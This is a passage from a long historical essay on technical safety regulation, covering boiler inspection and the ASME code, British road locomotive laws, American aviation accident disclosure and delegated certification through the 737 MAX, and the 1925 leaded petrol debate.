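As a commercial insurer, Hartford could refuse a policy to an owner who ignored the inspector's list, which the Manchester society at first could not do. Hartford insured a boiler only after the owner had put it in good repair. The company's report for February 1869, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, records that inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They found 22 overloaded safety valves and condemned four boilers as beyond repair.

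In one boiler, an inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and broke through it. The company said it had found many similar cases where the law already required annual inspection, because those laws, like the steamboat act of 1852, relied on the hydraulic test. An inspector who climbs inside can also see that a boiler is wasting away. A table in *Boiler Explosions*, in the January 1890 issue of the company's magazine, *The Locomotive*, lists 8,746 defects, 681 of them dangerous.

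The insurer's knowledge did little to protect boilers that nobody insured or inspected. Hartford counted 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions, with 47.

### The Grover shoe factory

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. (Histories from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, or ASME, give 10 March, but the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) and the boiler's insurer give the 20th.) Part of the building collapsed, gas from broken pipes fed a fire, and many people trapped in the wreckage burned to death. The explosion and fire killed 58 people and injured 117.

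The boiler that exploded at Brockton was insured and inspected and had a clean record, according to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905). It was built in Cambridgeport in 1891, and inspectors tested it with water at 150 pounds per square inch before it left the shop. On 28 December 1904 an inspector went inside, found no defects and pronounced it perfectly safe. As far as the records show, the boiler then stood idle until the day before the explosion. Searchers found its soft-metal plug unmelted, a sign that the water had not run low.

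The fault was in the seam, a lap joint, which the maker had formed by rolling each plate into a cylinder, overlapping its edges and riveting them together. A crack can start on the face where the two layers touch and spread through most of the plate before anything shows on either side. It does not leak until it breaks through or reaches a rivet hole. The company said that finding such a crack was extremely difficult and, in this case, had probably been impossible.

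Two state inspectors and three inspectors from insurance companies told the inquest that an inspection could not have found the crack. The insurer whose inspector had just passed the boiler said the same and had every reason to, but American Machinist had earlier published the same claim about another boiler, whose crack would have shown only if someone had cut the boiler to pieces. The district attorney found no one criminally responsible and put the moral blame on whoever had devised the lap joint.

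The lap joint was a sensible place to look, because the company itself called hidden cracks in such joints "well-known sources of danger", even though nobody could tell whether a given joint had one. A regulator could require a different kind of seam without being able to see inside the existing one. In a butt joint the plates meet edge to edge under riveted cover strips, so the shell keeps a true circle and bends less at the joint. Some modern steam enthusiasts argue that the real cause was punching rivet holes, which hardened the metal around them, and that many well-made lap joints ran safely for decades. If they are right, the ban on lap joints that followed was broader than necessary, though the type of joint was much easier to check than how somebody had made a hole fourteen years earlier.

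The disaster also shows a limit of insurance. The insurers knew that lap joints were dangerous and went on covering them. They could set premiums that covered an occasional payout, but premiums that suit the insurer and the factory owner may still leave the workers in danger.

### The code of 1914 and its opponents

After the Grover explosion, a five-member Board of Boiler Rules wrote a short set of rules that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. The rules capped the pressure in cast-iron boilers at 25 pounds per square inch and covered details such as plugs and rivets, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Other states began to write their own rules, so a maker's boiler might be legal in one state and illegal in the next.

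ASME started work on a common code in 1911. The 1914 edition, *Rules for the Construction of Stationary Boilers and for Allowable Working Pressures*, filled 114 small pages. Much of it was prescriptive; for example, it required butt joints along the length of all but the smaller boilers. That rule would have ruled out a new boiler like Grover's, which was six feet across.

Some engineers and company officials objected that the code was too regulatory or too complicated, and some boiler makers opposed limits on steam pressure. Several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements from those for stationary boilers. They had a fair version of the claim that no single measure fits all uses, since a locomotive boiler is shaken all day as it travels and has to fit on wheels. That difference justified separate rules for locomotives, but it didn't justify leaving factory boilers unregulated.

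John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, was the fiercest opponent. In a 1914 letter he protested against "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company and others. As ASME reports it, his complaint was about state power and unfair competition, and did not depend on boilers being hard to understand.

### How a private code becomes law

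An engineering society cannot fine anyone. Its code gains legal force when a legislature copies or cites it in a statute, or when a state agency that the legislature has empowered to set standards adopts it. California shows how the second route can work. A 1911 law let the state's Industrial Accident Commission "fix standards" and enforce safety orders, and in 1913 the legislature gave the commission the job of developing industrial standards, according to Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction*. The commission could then issue detailed boiler orders without returning to the legislature for each technical detail. Politics still limited the orders, which exempted boilers used only for farming, the group that legislators had protected in the 1890s.

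An authorised inspector also has to check that the maker follows the code, by watching the work and testing the boiler. A stamp on the finished boiler then shows officials elsewhere that it complies. At first each state wanted its own stamp. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps. In December 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that states would accept one another's inspections. Myers described the board as the enforcement arm of the ASME code committee.

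This arrangement answers two versions of the complexity argument. Makers and insurers bring their knowledge to the committees, and the committees can revise the text more easily than a legislature can. By 2001 the code ran to more than 16,000 pages, and over 800 volunteers maintained it. ASME counted 49 states that had adopted parts of it by law. Each state could still choose whether to adopt it, and the National Board reported that South Carolina got its boiler law only in 2005.

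### Whether it made boilers safer

Leveson, in the IEEE PSES newsletter, compares 14 deaths from boiler explosions in Britain in 1905 with 383 in the United States, a ratio of about 27 to 1. She attributes the British figure to high standards that Britain enforced in the late nineteenth century. The difference looks like decisive evidence for regulation.

The British figure comes from a year with unusually few deaths. Moggridge's table gives 14 for 1904–5 and 25 for the following year, and the average from 1882 to 1914 was 26.3. Using the average reduces the ratio to about 15 to 1. The American total is unusually high because it includes Grover and, if it counts naval vessels, the gunboat *Bennington*, whose boiler killed 66 people in July, according to the *List of boiler explosions*. Without those two disasters it would be 259, about ten times the British average. The United States also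 had roughly twice as many people.

Leveson does not give the number of boilers in either country, which matters most to the comparison. ASME puts the American total at about 100,000 in 1890. Boiler numbers alone could explain even the reduced gap only if the United States had ten times as many boilers as Britain, which seems unlikely given how many steam-driven mills Britain had. If anything, the definitions make the American record look better by comparison, because the British definition was broad. The act of 1882, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, covered any closed vessel that made steam or took in steam for heating, and Moggridge's count includes bakers' ovens, steam pipes and a press for finishing stockings. British boilers were probably safer, but by much less than 27 to 1.

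It is harder to credit British law with the fall in deaths. For most of this period the law required reports and inquiries after an explosion but no general inspection beforehand. Factory owners did not have to have their boilers examined until the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901, which required it at least every fourteen months. Deaths had already fallen by then. Fletcher put deaths at sixty to seventy a year in the 1870s. There were 35 in the first year of the 1882 act, which was too early for the act to have had much effect. Deaths averaged 29 a year over the act's first eight years and 22 over the eight years to 1914. Voluntary inspection, better boilers, published inquiries and the threat of stricter law all came in the same decades, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

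There is even less evidence for the American code. ASME calls the safety record of boilers built to it outstanding but gives no explosion rates for the years just after 1915, when comparing states that had adopted the code with those that had not would have been most informative. *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (ACHR News, 2002) reports only 14 deaths in 2000 and 12 in 2001, from National Board counts that include other pressure vessels. Between 1905 and 2001, however, welding replaced riveting, automatic controls replaced many attendants and electric motors replaced most factory steam engines. The code may have contributed a great deal to the improvement, but a comparison across ninety-six years cannot show how much.

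### Who writes the code

A company can gain a great deal by influencing the wording of a code that the law enforces. The best-known example reached the US Supreme Court as *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had begun to win business from the dominant maker, McDonnell & Miller. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. In 1971 he and his colleagues drafted a letter asking the society about cut-offs with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. The subcommittee's chairman, an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler, helped word the question and then drafted the society's answer. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used that answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

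The court held ASME liable under antitrust law even though the society had gained nothing from the scheme, because the men had acted with its apparent authority. The case shows that the danger Parker described was real, though it does not vindicate his accusations of 1914 or prove that the boiler code as a whole was unsafe or rigged. The people who know enough to write a technical rule often work for companies that the rule will help or hurt. A state that adopts such a code needs some way to check the committee, such as open records, members from outside the industry or a rule against members interpreting clauses that affect their competitors.

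### The Locomotive Acts

While Parliament left factory boilers largely to their owners, it strictly controlled steam engines on the road, and opponents of early regulation often cite the result. The Locomotive Act of 1861 allowed ten miles an hour on the open road and five in towns. The act of 1865 cut those limits to four and two, and required three people to work each vehicle, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. An amending act of 1878 dropped the flag in England and shortened the distance to twenty yards, though somebody still had to walk in front. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) instead repeats the usual account that the flag lasted until 1896. The act of 1896 ended the requirement for someone to walk ahead of light vehicles and raised their limit to fourteen miles an hour.

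Traction engines weighed up to fourteen tons, frightened horses and had already caused fatal accidents. One member of Parliament described machines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. The rules also suited railways and horse-drawn carriage operators, who lobbied for them, although Lindsey's source for the lobbying is a 2015 newspaper article. Members had little idea what the right rule was. For how far ahead of the engine the walker should be, they proposed sixty yards and a hundred yards, each as a minimum and as a maximum. One member argued that ten miles an hour would be better than two in London, because slow engines would block traffic.

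Parliament had written the rules for heavy traction engines, but its definition covered any road vehicle that moved without animal power, so a one-ton motor car fell under the same law. No official could change the definition, and Parliament took about a decade after the first practical petrol cars to do so. In this case of the pacing problem, the people who said that technology had overtaken the rules were right.

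Lindsey reports a common opinion that the acts set Britain back thirty years and lost it the lead in the car industry, but expressly declines to prove it. Thirty years is doubtful for petrol cars, because Benz and Daimler did not build theirs in Germany until the mid-1880s, which leaves about ten years in which the acts could have held British makers back. The delay may have been longer for steam carriages, which the law restricted for the whole period. Lindsey does not estimate the delay or the number of accidents that the slow speeds prevented.

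## Aviation from 1926: published accident findings and delegated certification

American aviation companies asked for federal safety rules for years before Congress provided for them in the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The complexity argument came up later, over the narrower questions of whether outsiders could understand accident investigators' findings and whether government engineers could keep up with the engineers who designed the aircraft.

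### Why aviation asked for rules

In 1921 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, told a congressman that aviation was "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the federal government". He was exaggerating, since boiler makers had campaigned for inspection laws in the 1890s. But more than fifty executives, speaking for airlines, manufacturers and pilots, did petition the President for federal leadership that year, according to McMillan Johnson's *Taking Off* (2011). Some AI companies would also ask for rules a century later.

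One of their worries was public fear. After the First World War, the government sold thousands of surplus training aircraft cheaply, and pilots toured the country in them, performing stunts and selling rides. No federal official licensed these pilots or checked their aircraft. TIME's *Dangerous Gypsies* reprinted figures from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, which counted 1,200 civilian aircraft in 1922. Established companies flew half of them and had 12 accidents, or 2 per 100 aircraft. Itinerant pilots had 122 accidents, or about 20 per 100 aircraft if they flew the other half. The Chamber was a trade body with an interest in this comparison, and it did not adjust for hours flown, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain by counting alone. The Harvard Crimson's *National Aeronautical Association Has Many Objects* quoted an industry speaker at Harvard in 1922 who blamed most accidents on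 incompetent pilots and unsafe machines. The speaker wanted licensing, which Massachusetts already had, to cover the whole country.

Insurance was another reason. Several large insurers entered aviation in 1919 but soon left because in some cases they paid out twice what they collected in premiums, according to Sweeney's 1928 paper *Aircraft Insurance*. Only Travelers stayed, and it covered only liability. Manufacturers hoped that a federal certificate would weed out bad designs and reassure buyers, and airline executives feared that each state would otherwise write its own rules.

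Like the boiler makers, these companies stood to gain from rules that would shut out cheap and careless competitors, but they did not all agree. In 1925 the magazine *Aviation*, now Aviation Week (1925), warned manufacturers and operators that strict regulation might seriously affect commercial flying.

The objections in Congress instead concerned the powers of the states, the cost of airports and the rights of landowners to the air above their property, according to Downs in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. The balance shifted toward regulation in 1925, when Congress gave the airmail routes to private companies and so acquired an interest in how safely they flew. The Morrow Board, which President Coolidge had appointed, and a House committee under Florian Lampert then both recommended a bureau for civil flying in the Commerce Department. The U.S. Naval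 Institute printed the Lampert committee's proposals in *Report Lampert Aircraft Committee* (1926). Coolidge signed the act on 20 May 1926.

### Approving a design and licensing a pilot

The Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch issued its first regulations on 31 December 1926. They introduced type certification, which let officials approve a design once instead of analysing every copy from scratch. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate* sets out the steps. A manufacturer sent in drawings, a diagram of how the aircraft balanced under different loads, a description of the engine and structure, and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer. If the Branch approved the design, an inspector checked that a finished aircraft matched it exactly, and the aircraft then went through flight tests. The manufacturer then had to state under oath every quarter how many copies it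 had built and that they all matched the approved design. Any change needed the department's consent.

The procedure addressed information asymmetry by requiring the manufacturer to hand over its calculations, which the Branch promised in return to keep confidential. A manufacturer could decline to apply, but then the Branch had to analyse and test each of its aircraft separately.

The first type certificate went to the Buhl Airster, an open three-seat biplane, in March 1927, two months after the company applied. John Hosch, who signed it for the government, had earned his engineering degree less than two years earlier. The Branch had little money and few staff, and in October it published a handbook of minimum engineering standards to speed up approvals. The Branch issued 21 type certificates that year.

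Pilots had to pass a medical examination, a written test and a flight test. By 1928, Sweeney reports, a private pilot needed 10 hours of solo flying before taking the tests, an industrial pilot needed 50, and a transport pilot, who could carry passengers, needed 200. Mechanics needed licences too, and failing to apply could cost $500, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now regulates American flying.

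The licences helped insurers judge pilots. Earlier, some underwriters had required at least forty hours' solo flying and asked for the pilot's name and history. But Sweeney found that insurers still would not accept every transport pilot, because someone who was a good risk in a three-engined Fokker might be a poor one in a three-engined Ford. New groups of insurers entered the business in 1928, and premiums fell sharply. Licensing probably helped, although competition would have lowered premiums anyway.

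### The fight over accident findings

The 1926 act also told the department to "investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents" in civil flying. William MacCracken, a lawyer and pilot who had helped write the act, became the first head of the Branch and at first released detailed reports. Randy Johnson's *The "Rock"* (2000) reports that pilots, manufacturers and operators protested, and that the Branch retreated to publishing statistics every six months. Its analysts assigned a percentage to each contributory cause of an accident, but the Branch published only the totals. Clarence Young, MacCracken's deputy and later his successor, promised in 1928 that this method would reveal the exact cause of accidents. An airline can learn from such totals that engines fail more often than wings, but not which part of which engine to check.

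The act had given the Branch two jobs, to encourage commercial flying and to regulate it, and here they conflicted.

In September 1929 an airliner crashed near Mount Taylor in New Mexico. Sam Bratton, a senator from that state, asked the department for details of all earlier accidents in interstate flying. He also wanted the Senate to study moving airline regulation to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already published the causes of railway accidents. According to an editorial in the *Washington Daily News*, his opponents held that the railways had gone seventy years without regulation and that the airlines should be "let alone awhile". The newspaper compared this to waiting until a child was grown before teaching him good habits. The opponents' case rested on the industry's youth and on equal treatment with the railways, not on crashes being hard to explain. That month TIME's *Flights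 & Flyers* (1929) reported from an industry meeting that the airlines wanted to handle any regulation of rates and similar matters themselves, but thought that a federal commission was inevitable and that submitting early would look good.

The Senate rejected Bratton's resolution, but in October it passed a narrower one that forced the department to disclose the causes of two accidents. In January 1930 a crash in California killed sixteen people. Days later another killed seven near an airport in the Midwest, and the company's pilots and mechanics destroyed the wreckage as soon as the bodies had been removed. A federal inspection supervisor had given them permission, explaining that "we are trying to sell aviation to the public" and that wreckage made a bad impression.

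MacCracken, by then back in private practice, gave the fullest defence of secrecy. He argued that witnesses to a crash often knew nothing about flying, and that an inspector who contradicted them would have to defend himself in the newspapers. Investigators who had to justify their findings to a public with little knowledge of aviation would write "unknown" to be safe. He also argued that witnesses who expected publicity would give bare facts and withhold their opinions. Senator Hiram Bingham gave the example of a fatal crash that inspectors could not explain until a friend of the dead pilot admitted, in confidence, that the two of them had been drinking beforehand.

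The claim that the public could not understand a crash is a version of the complexity argument, and it was weak. The Secretary of Commerce admitted to senators that he had told one airline the cause of its accident but told the families of the dead nothing, so he could hardly say that the cause was too uncertain to state. Bingham's point about witnesses was much stronger, and it would hold for a simple machine too. Young could also show that secret findings led to changes. After the New Mexico crash the airline's course changed, and after the California crash the department required pilots carrying passengers to land if they were forced below 500 feet.

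In February 1930 the Attorney General advised that the half-yearly statistics satisfied the act. The Senate disagreed and voted 42 to 23 in May to demand the cause of every accident since 1926. In August, Young told an aviation convention that his position was fast becoming "untenable" and that Congress would have to change the law.

### The Rockne crash and the law of 1934

On 31 March 1931 a Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people aboard. One of them was Knute Rockne, the football coach at Notre Dame and one of the most famous men in the country. Three days later the Branch announced that the probable cause was ice, which had broken a propeller blade and caused vibration that shook the wing off. The investigators had inferred this partly because they could not find the propeller.

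Investigators then found the missing part in the ground beneath where the engine had landed. On 8 April the Branch withdrew its first account and said instead that ice had disabled the instruments, and that the pilot had lost his bearings in cloud, gone into a steep dive and broken the wing by pulling out too hard. In May the Branch grounded many Fokkers of the same type, because nobody could check the glued wooden structure inside the wing without removing its plywood skin. Inspectors had faced the same difficulty with the lap joint at Brockton.

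Officials had warned that causes were hard to establish, and this episode supports their warning. But the Branch recovered from publishing a wrong explanation by correcting it within five days. Saying nothing would not have kept speculation out of the newspapers, because reporters were already printing theories about ice and pilot error.

In June 1934, Congress gave the Commerce Department power to compel witnesses to testify in accident investigations and required it to publish its findings. Congress also barred anyone from using those findings, or the testimony behind them, as evidence in a lawsuit. The Interstate Commerce Commission's railway accident reports already had this protection.

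The 1934 rule against using accident investigations as evidence in lawsuits answered the best argument for keeping their findings secret. An investigator wants to know everything that might prevent another crash, including small mistakes that a court might not count as negligence. A mechanic who expects a lawyer to read his statement aloud in court has good reason to leave some of those mistakes out. The steamboat act of 1838 had done the opposite by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence, which gave everyone aboard a reason to say as little as possible. The 1934 rule burdens bereaved families, who cannot use the government's conclusion about the cause and have to prove it again from other evidence. A modified form of the rule is still in force. The National Transportation Safety Board, which now investigates crashes, publishes its findings, but courts may not admit its analysis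 or its conclusion about the probable cause.

Randy Johnson credits the press with the policy change. No accident figures show how many lives the new policy saved. Airline accidents had already fallen considerably from 1929 to 1930, while the findings were still secret.

### Confidential incident reports

An investigation of this kind starts only after a crash, but most dangerous mistakes do not cause one. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a ridge because its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

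Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA. A pilot, controller or mechanic who has made or seen a dangerous mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA's analysts may telephone for more detail. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form as a receipt, and put the account in a database that anyone can search. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it normally waives the penalty, provided the mistake was not deliberate and was reported to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

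The scheme lets people report in confidence, which MacCracken argued makes them talk more freely, and still lets everyone read what they said. Its weakness is that reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports about one airport may mean more danger there or only more conscientious pilots.

Airlines also pool flight-recorder data and crew reports with the FAA after removing the names. In 2019 the Transportation Secretary appointed a panel of aviation experts to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) praised the data-sharing programme but found that the engineers who approve aircraft could not easily get the data and received results only after months of analysis. More data would not always have helped them. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, analysts searched American flight records and found no earlier case of the stabiliser moving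 on its own in that model.

### How safe flying became

The Special Committee reports that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. If each passenger flew roughly a thousand miles, the rate fell from about 80 deaths per 100 billion passenger-miles to less than one.

The first year makes the fall look steeper than it was. Three crashes in the twelve months to September 1996, near Cali in Colombia, in the Florida Everglades and off Long Island, killed about 500 people. In the last year, a rate of 0.6 means around six deaths among about a billion passengers. Both 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, happened in that same financial year, but the figure excludes them because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft. The figure is a fair measure of American airlines' safety, but a poor measure of how well the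 FAA approves aircraft that American companies sell worldwide.

Even so, flying became very safe, and few other industries have done as much to learn from their failures. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from published findings and confidential reports, because jet engines, radar, simulators and better weather forecasts came into use during the same decades.

### Manufacturers' employees as inspectors

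From the start, the government has relied on outsiders for some of its checking. In February 1927 the Branch named 57 private doctors to examine pilots, and the FAA counts them as its first designees, private people who act on its behalf. Engineers working for manufacturers became designees after a 1938 law. In 1956 the government began delegating work to whole companies, and a 2005 rule created the present form, Organization Designation Authorization.

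Under this system, a company such as Boeing sets up a unit of its own employees who examine drawings, witness tests and confirm that parts of a design meet FAA rules. Boeing selects and pays them under a manual that the FAA has approved. While doing this work, they legally represent the FAA, and the company must protect them from commercial pressure. An FAA team supervises the unit and audits it in detail every two years. The FAA keeps some decisions, such as exemptions and special rules for unusual designs. At the time of the Special Committee's review, Boeing's unit had 1,399 members. The FAA's entire aircraft certification service had about 1,340 staff and some 7,500 designees across the industry.

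In aviation, the regulator itself made the complexity argument. According to the committee, the FAA acknowledged that it had neither the resources nor the ability to keep pace with changing technology. The committee adds that engineers who join the agency gradually lose touch with the latest work in industry. Congress could have funded more staff, and the committee says that without delegation the FAA would need a large increase in technical resources. Keeping engineers up to date is harder, although secondments and training would help.

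At a congressional review of this arrangement in 1973, Representative Jack Brooks said that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board replied that the problems the board had seen were isolated and came mostly from how the FAA carried out delegation, rather than from the idea itself. Congress left the system alone and later passed laws in 2012 and 2018 telling the FAA to expand it. The 2018 law took effect that October, the month of the first 737 MAX crash.

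### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft the FAA first approved in 1967. Boeing applied to amend the existing type certificate, so the FAA looked only at what had changed and what those changes affected. The new model had larger engines in a new position, which altered how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

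When the aircraft seemed close to a stall, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle at which air met the wing, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again seconds after the pilot corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and everyone aboard both aircraft died.

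The certification programme had 93 plans. The FAA at first kept 58 and gave 35 to Boeing's unit, then later handed over more as its confidence grew. Boeing's application listed twelve significant changes to the aircraft, and MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions".

Boeing analysed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It rated the danger as lower than that of a runaway stabiliser, an emergency for which pilots already trained. The FAA accepted this assessment and concluded that pilots needed no extra training. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off, so they did not show how a crew would cope with all of them at once. Someone without rare expertise in software could have noticed the omission by asking what else the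 pilots would see and hear.

Boeing also withheld information. The House Transportation Committee found that in 2013 Boeing employees had proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because calling it new might bring more certification and training work. A Boeing engineer with authority to act for the FAA agreed. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The two had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but did not tell the group. The group removed MCAS from its report, and the pilot manuals did not explain the system. A jury later acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud.

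Delegation was therefore only part of the problem, since a company can also withhold a fact from government engineers, and the FAA had itself accepted Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react. But the 2013 episode was the kind of failure Brooks had feared, because the person who should have objected on the FAA's behalf worked for Boeing. An agency that delegates because it lacks expertise still needs considerable expertise to decide which items to keep. A panel of international aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

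### The defence of delegation and the reforms

The Special Committee defended the system in January 2020. It called the term "self-certification" inaccurate because, it said, designees work under strict FAA oversight and multiply the number of experts who check an aircraft. It argued that without designees, new designs would wait in a long queue, including ones that make flying safer. Canada and Europe also delegate. The committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new type certificate would have produced a safer 737 MAX, and all the experts said no.

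It did find that nobody had been required to assess the aircraft's safety as a whole, that communication had sometimes been fragmented, and that several assumptions about pilots looked doubtful in hindsight. It accepted that commercial priorities could conflict with safety inside a company's unit. One of its main proposals was a management-based rule requiring manufacturers to run company-wide safety management systems, as airlines already had to.

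The committee's evidence was more useful for describing the system than for judging it. The committee called its work collaborative and said it did not investigate or look for fault. Many of its witnesses worked for the FAA, Boeing or the wider industry. Senator Maria Cantwell replied the next day that the report "falls short", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020). HeraldNet reported that two leading House Democrats planned a bill to remove some or all of Boeing's delegated authority.

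Congress tightened delegation instead of ending it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight without the pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a safety assessment before delegating it, which was the step that had failed with MCAS. The act requires the FAA to approve new members of a company's unit and forbids managers to interfere with them. The FAA (2022) published its plan for carrying out the Special Committee's recommendations, including those on delegation. A 2024 rule made safety management systems compulsory for manufacturers.

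The 2020 act also set up an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies like Boeing, and this one did look for faults. It began work in 2023 and reported in February 2024, weeks after a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It found a "disconnect" between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Boeing had reorganised its delegated certification unit to give managers fewer chances to retaliate against members who raised concerns. Some chances remained, so the unit still lacked the full independence on which the Special Committee's defence depended.

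The FAA has nevertheless kept delegated certification, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years. It has been more cautious about the final check on each finished aircraft. It took that work back from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of the work, with Boeing's employees and FAA inspectors issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA regularly compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's employees on the same production line, which it did not do before the crashes.

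## Chemicals from 1925: who has to prove safety

An American aircraft maker has to show federal officials that a design is sound before they certify it. For most of the twentieth century, an American chemical maker did not have to show anyone that a new compound was safe, unless it was for a product such as a medicine or a pesticide. The burden of proof was on officials, who had to show that a compound was dangerous before they could restrict it. This burden matters most when little is known, because whoever carries it will then usually fail. A manufacturer who says that nobody yet understands a chemical's risks may therefore be supporting its sale under a law that requires officials to prove danger, but undermining it under a law that requires manufacturers to prove safety.

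### Leaded petrol

Early car engines wasted most of their fuel. Compressing the petrol and air more before ignition would have made them more efficient, but the mixture then burned too violently and the engine knocked. Engineers at General Motors found that adding one part of tetraethyl lead to about 1,300 parts of petrol stopped the knocking, and sales began in 1923. The next year, workers who made the concentrated liquid went mad and died. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, suspended sales in 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for 20 May. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the debate. Cumming told the delegates that no federal law let his service control shipments between states, even if the additive proved harmful.

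Everyone agreed that the concentrated liquid was deadly. They disagreed about the danger in garages and streets, where people would breathe small amounts of lead from exhaust for years. Robert Kehoe, a doctor at the University of Cincinnati who worked with Ethyl, promised that the company would stop distribution at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. But he said that so useful a material should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions". Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and said that only proof should stop it. Howard's point about petroleum was about benefits, while Kehoe made a version of the complexity argument by treating the lack of knowledge as a reason to carry on.

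Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, replied that lead acted slowly, built up in the body and usually caused no striking symptoms. She said a factory could control it, but nobody could control it across a whole country. She asked the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done in 1917 after a poisonous solvent in the coating of fighter planes caused twelve deaths.

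Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, estimated the lead exposure without help from Ethyl. He had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets, and he calculated that exhaust from leaded petrol would carry about 1.4 milligrams of lead with each litre of carbon monoxide. Someone who spent ten hours in a busy street would breathe four or five thousand litres of air, of which one part in 10,000 was carbon monoxide. Henderson estimated that this air would contain about half a milligram of lead. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning in time. His figure was an upper limit, because it assumed that no lead stayed in the exhaust system, but it was a reasonable warning.

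Some evidence suggested the fuel was safe. Health officers in Ohio had found no illness among filling-station workers, and a naval officer had flown for ten hours with exhaust in his face and passed a medical examination. These observations could rule out quick poisoning but not the slow kind that Hamilton described. Francis Patterson, a Pennsylvania official, argued that a committee could learn how the fuel affected filling-station workers only if the stations kept selling it. This was the Collingridge dilemma, and it meant testing the fuel on the public. Henderson answered that researchers could supply some garages for an experiment without selling the fuel to everyone.

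The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven. The first draft of its resolution would also have stopped sales until the committee reported. Ethyl's representatives objected, and the delegates instead praised the company for stopping sales voluntarily. The committee had about seven months to assess a slow-acting poison. In *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926), the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer use might show otherwise and called for further study.

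Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, had persuaded the conference to ask for the investigation to be funded only with public money. She had good reason to distrust company funding. Henderson said that Ethyl had approached independent scientists in 1922 and dropped the matter after they asked for a free hand. The company replied that it had asked the federal Bureau of Mines and Columbia University to do studies. Earlier that month The World, a New York newspaper, had reported critics' complaint that the manufacturers could influence the Bureau's tests. After 1926 the government left most of the research to industry, and Kehoe ran the main laboratory with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. The historian William Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history* describes how companies financed sympathetic scientists, who then became the guardians of the criteria for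 judging lead's effects.

One of those criteria was already in dispute in 1925. Kehoe had found as much lead in people with no known exposure as in people who worked with the additive, and concluded that the amounts did not matter. Frederick Flinn of Columbia objected that lead was not common in normal people. For decades afterward, Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson pointed out that Kehoe's comparison was flawed because the supposedly unexposed people carried far more lead than their ancestors had. By the early 1970s American cars emitted more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

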